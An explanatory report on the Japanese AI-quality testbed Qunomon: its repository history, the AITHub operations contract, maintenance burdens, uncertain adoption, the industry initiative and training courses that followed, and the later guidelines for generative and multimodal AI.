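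The repository holding Qunomon's code and its history almost certainly moved to the GitHub account "qunomon". In August 2025, its old address led to a page headed "qunomon/qunomon", where the first word is the account name. GitHub redirects visitors this way when an owner transfers a repository, whereas copying the code would have left the original at the old address.

The move had therefore happened by August 2025, but its exact date is unclear. AIST's catalogue of AITs was still available at an aistairc address that May, though the code could already have moved without the documentation.

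AIST also reorganised the tests, called AITs. In May 2024, according to Qunomon's list of preinstalled AITs, each one had its own repository under the aistairc account. By March 2026, AIST kept the published AITs in a single repository under the qunomon account, where developers switch to a separate branch for each test. Older instructions may therefore point to repositories that are no longer in the same place.

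The documentation under the new account includes the *AIT Guide* (2023), which has an AIST copyright notice, so the change of account name does not indicate that AIST has handed the project to someone else.

### What it takes to run AITHub

Running a service that accepts tests from strangers takes more staff than publishing code on GitHub. In *AITHub システムの運営支援作業*, the specification for an operations support contract ending in September 2024, AIST asked for at least two people to work a total of about 80 hours a week and coordinate a project team of about six.

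AITHub was due to open in the same fiscal year. It was to run on Amazon's cloud service, and the contractor had to keep its operating system secure and watch for network problems. The contractor's other main job was to check newly registered AITs and record the results. If a test seemed to have a security or copyright problem, the contractor had to work with the submitter to fix it.

The security checks matter because an AIT reads a company's models and data, and its container can normally connect to the internet. Unless someone blocks the connection, a malicious AIT could measure a model's accuracy correctly and also send the model to an outsider. A developer could also cause copyright problems unintentionally, for instance by including sample images without permission.

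AIST doesn't specify whether the contractor must finish these checks before other users can download a test. If the checks come afterwards, the first users take the risk of running an unchecked test. A cautious company could read the code first or run new tests on a machine with no internet connection.

The contractor also had to fix faults that stopped AITs from installing through AITHub, and to write at least one new AIT as an example of good practice. AIST wanted someone on the team to have used its development kit and to know the Guideline well. The tool was so new in 2024 that few outside contractors are likely to have had that experience.

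The specification covers the work AIST expected, so it doesn't show how many people submitted tests. Two full-time staff would be a lot for a hub with only a few dozen AITs, but much of the work, such as security updates, is the same however many tests there are.

### Signs of upkeep

The best evidence of recent work on Qunomon is the growth of its catalogue, which doubled to 24 AITs between the copies of September 2025 and March 2026. If the older copy was up to date, AIST published 12 tests in about six months, well after NEDO's funding for the original project had ended. But the documentation has existed at two addresses, and the older copy may come from a page that was no longer being updated, so some of these tests may have been published before September 2025.

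Other parts of the documentation are out of date. The copyright year in the developer guide is 2023, which is weak evidence by itself because authors often forget to change it. The sample AIT uses a version of pandas that came out in June 2023, so AIST must have revised the sample after that. But the sample's link to the third edition of the Guideline has been out of date since December 2023.

An outdated link has little effect on someone learning to write a test, but it matters more if developers copy it into their own AITs, because it leads users to a superseded list of characteristics.

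AIST advises tying an AIT to exact library versions, but such an AIT gets no security fixes unless someone updates it. It may also be unable to open a model that a team saved with a newer version of PyTorch or TensorFlow. The team would then get an ERR, and someone would have to update the test and check that it still measured the same thing.

Maintenance work grows with the number of AITs. With 24 in the catalogue, AIST may have 24 sets of libraries to maintain. Outside developers could help, but only if enough of them use Qunomon and care about keeping its tests working.

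### How much people use it

NEDO wanted companies to use the project's quality management methods in at least three real cases, and it reports a "double-digit" number, so at least ten. These cases are uses of the Guideline, which a company can follow with its own spreadsheets and test programs without installing Qunomon. NEDO mentions the release of Qunomon separately and doesn't say how many users it has.

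Most of the other evidence in the record is also about the Guideline:

- From June to December 2023, its web page had a little over 1,000 visits a month.
- A draft of the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business, published in December 2023, cited it 43 times in a 154-page annex.
- Three government bodies, including the FDMA, used its three layers of quality in a draft guideline on AI for industrial plant safety.
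- Much of its content went into ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety that came out in January 2024.

This is good evidence that the Guideline has influenced policy and standards in Japan and beyond. That influence helps Qunomon indirectly, because a company that already organises its quality work around the Guideline has more reason to want a tool with the same headings. But adopting a testbed takes much more work than reading a guideline, since it means installing software, preparing data and training staff, so many organisations could read the Guideline without ever adopting Qunomon.

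AIST ran trials to test whether the project's methods could work on realistic problems, such as inspecting products in a factory, detecting people near a smart wheelchair, finding faults in data from household appliances and judging the mood of product reviews. Because AIST developed these trials itself, they can't show that outsiders would choose Qunomon.

The only usage figure for the Qunomon software itself is its number of GitHub forks, which was five in August 2025. A fork is a copy of a repository that a user makes under their own account, usually to change the code or propose a correction.

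Five forks suggest that few outsiders were working on the code in public, but forks are a poor measure of use. Because Qunomon runs locally, a company can download it and test confidential models for years without forking it. Writing a private AIT from AIST's template doesn't require a fork of Qunomon either. Some people also fork a project out of curiosity and never run it. Qunomon could therefore have had anywhere from a handful of users to several hundred.

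AIST could narrow this range. GitHub shows repository owners how many times their code was downloaded with Git in the previous two weeks, although this count would include some automated and repeat downloads. A few detailed accounts from companies would be more informative, especially if the companies explained which AITs they used and whether the results changed a product decision.

It is unclear whether any company outside the project uses Qunomon regularly. NEDO names none in its summary of the results or its detailed entry on the research. Some firms may keep quiet because a quality report can reveal a product's weaknesses. Public evidence shows that AIST has released a working tool and continued to add tests, but not that the tool is widely used.

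### Handing the work to industry

NEDO gave the software away because it thought that methods for checking AI quality would do more good if many companies used them than if a few patent holders sold them. Only one of the programme's 83 patent applications came from research on the Guideline and Qunomon. For basic technology of this kind, NEDO wanted researchers to publish their software and then form a group to share and develop it.

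That group is the AI Quality Management Initiative, which began on 31 July 2024. In the founding announcement, its founders argued that companies cannot keep up with every new regulation and technique alone and waste effort by solving the same problems separately. They also wanted to give regulators a common view from industry.

At the start, 妹尾 listed 23 provisional members, including three from AIST and others from Toyota, Denso, Hitachi and Fujitsu. They joined as individual volunteers, so their membership did not commit their employers or show that those employers used Qunomon. By October 2025, NEDO counted participants from about 50 companies.

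妹尾 proposed that a successor project at AIST extend the testbed, prepare more AITs and carry out further trials, while companies turn the testbed into a commercial product. The initiative would support the companies by sharing examples, training staff and passing their requests back to the researchers. One of its working groups planned hands-on events for tools, and another planned to study how tools could make quality checks less laborious.

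A commercial version could solve some of the problems with upkeep. Paying customers can expect regular updates and technical support when a test fails, neither of which comes with a free download. But a company would have to believe that enough customers would pay. It would also compete with Citadel AI, one of the initiative's early members, which already sells its own software for testing AI systems.

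NEDO began funding a course on AI quality management in the second half of fiscal 2023. Each round had just over 20 places, and all five rounds up to September 2025 were full. Together they taught more than 100 company engineers about the Guideline. NEDO required participants to attend in person so that they could discuss shared problems and make contacts at other companies.

The courses have continued. AIST's *AI品質マネジメント講座 第7期のご案内* (2026) announced three rounds and a summer camp for that year, aimed at planners, compliance staff and buyers as well as developers and testers. The full classes are good evidence of demand for help with AI quality. That demand may not extend to Qunomon, since someone who commissions an AI system may need to know what to ask for without running any tests.

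### Guidelines for generative AI

By the time NEDO's funding for Qunomon ended, companies were asking AIST for a guideline for services that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In August 2024, the researchers held a 33-person retreat with staff from companies that offered such services or planned to. The result was AIST's *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン*, published in May 2025. It is voluntary, like the original Guideline.

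The new guideline is based on a different way of building software from the 2020 Guideline, as *マルチモーダルAIのセーフティと共通基盤* (大岩, 2026) explains. Under the 2020 Guideline, developers build a dataset to match their specification, train a model on it, and test the model against the structure of the data. With generative AI, they usually start from a general-purpose model that someone else trained and that doesn't correspond to their specification at all. They then add guardrails, which are outside controls that keep the system within the specification.

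Many of Qunomon's tests suit the older approach. The team with the delivery cart collected its own training images, so it can check whether they cover red signals in snow. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on another firm's model typically can't inspect the training data, so a dataset coverage test is of little use for the model itself. The company could still run such a test on its own evaluation questions, for example to check that they cover every product and type of complaint.

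A company could itself register the generative AI guideline in Qunomon, but it is unclear whether AIST has prepared a ready-made version. The five language-model AITs would be a start, but no test in the March 2026 catalogue is designed to check whether a guardrail blocks dangerous requests, or whether it also blocks harmless ones.

AIST has since turned to multimodal AI, which combines text with images and other kinds of data, and published a guideline for it in March 2026 as part of a new NEDO project on AI safety. The original Guideline is still used as a reference. The *Data quality management guidebook*, which Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) published in May 2026, has an appendix on the Guideline's fourth edition. To keep Qunomon current, someone will have to turn the newer guidelines into tests, as AIST's researchers did for the first one.
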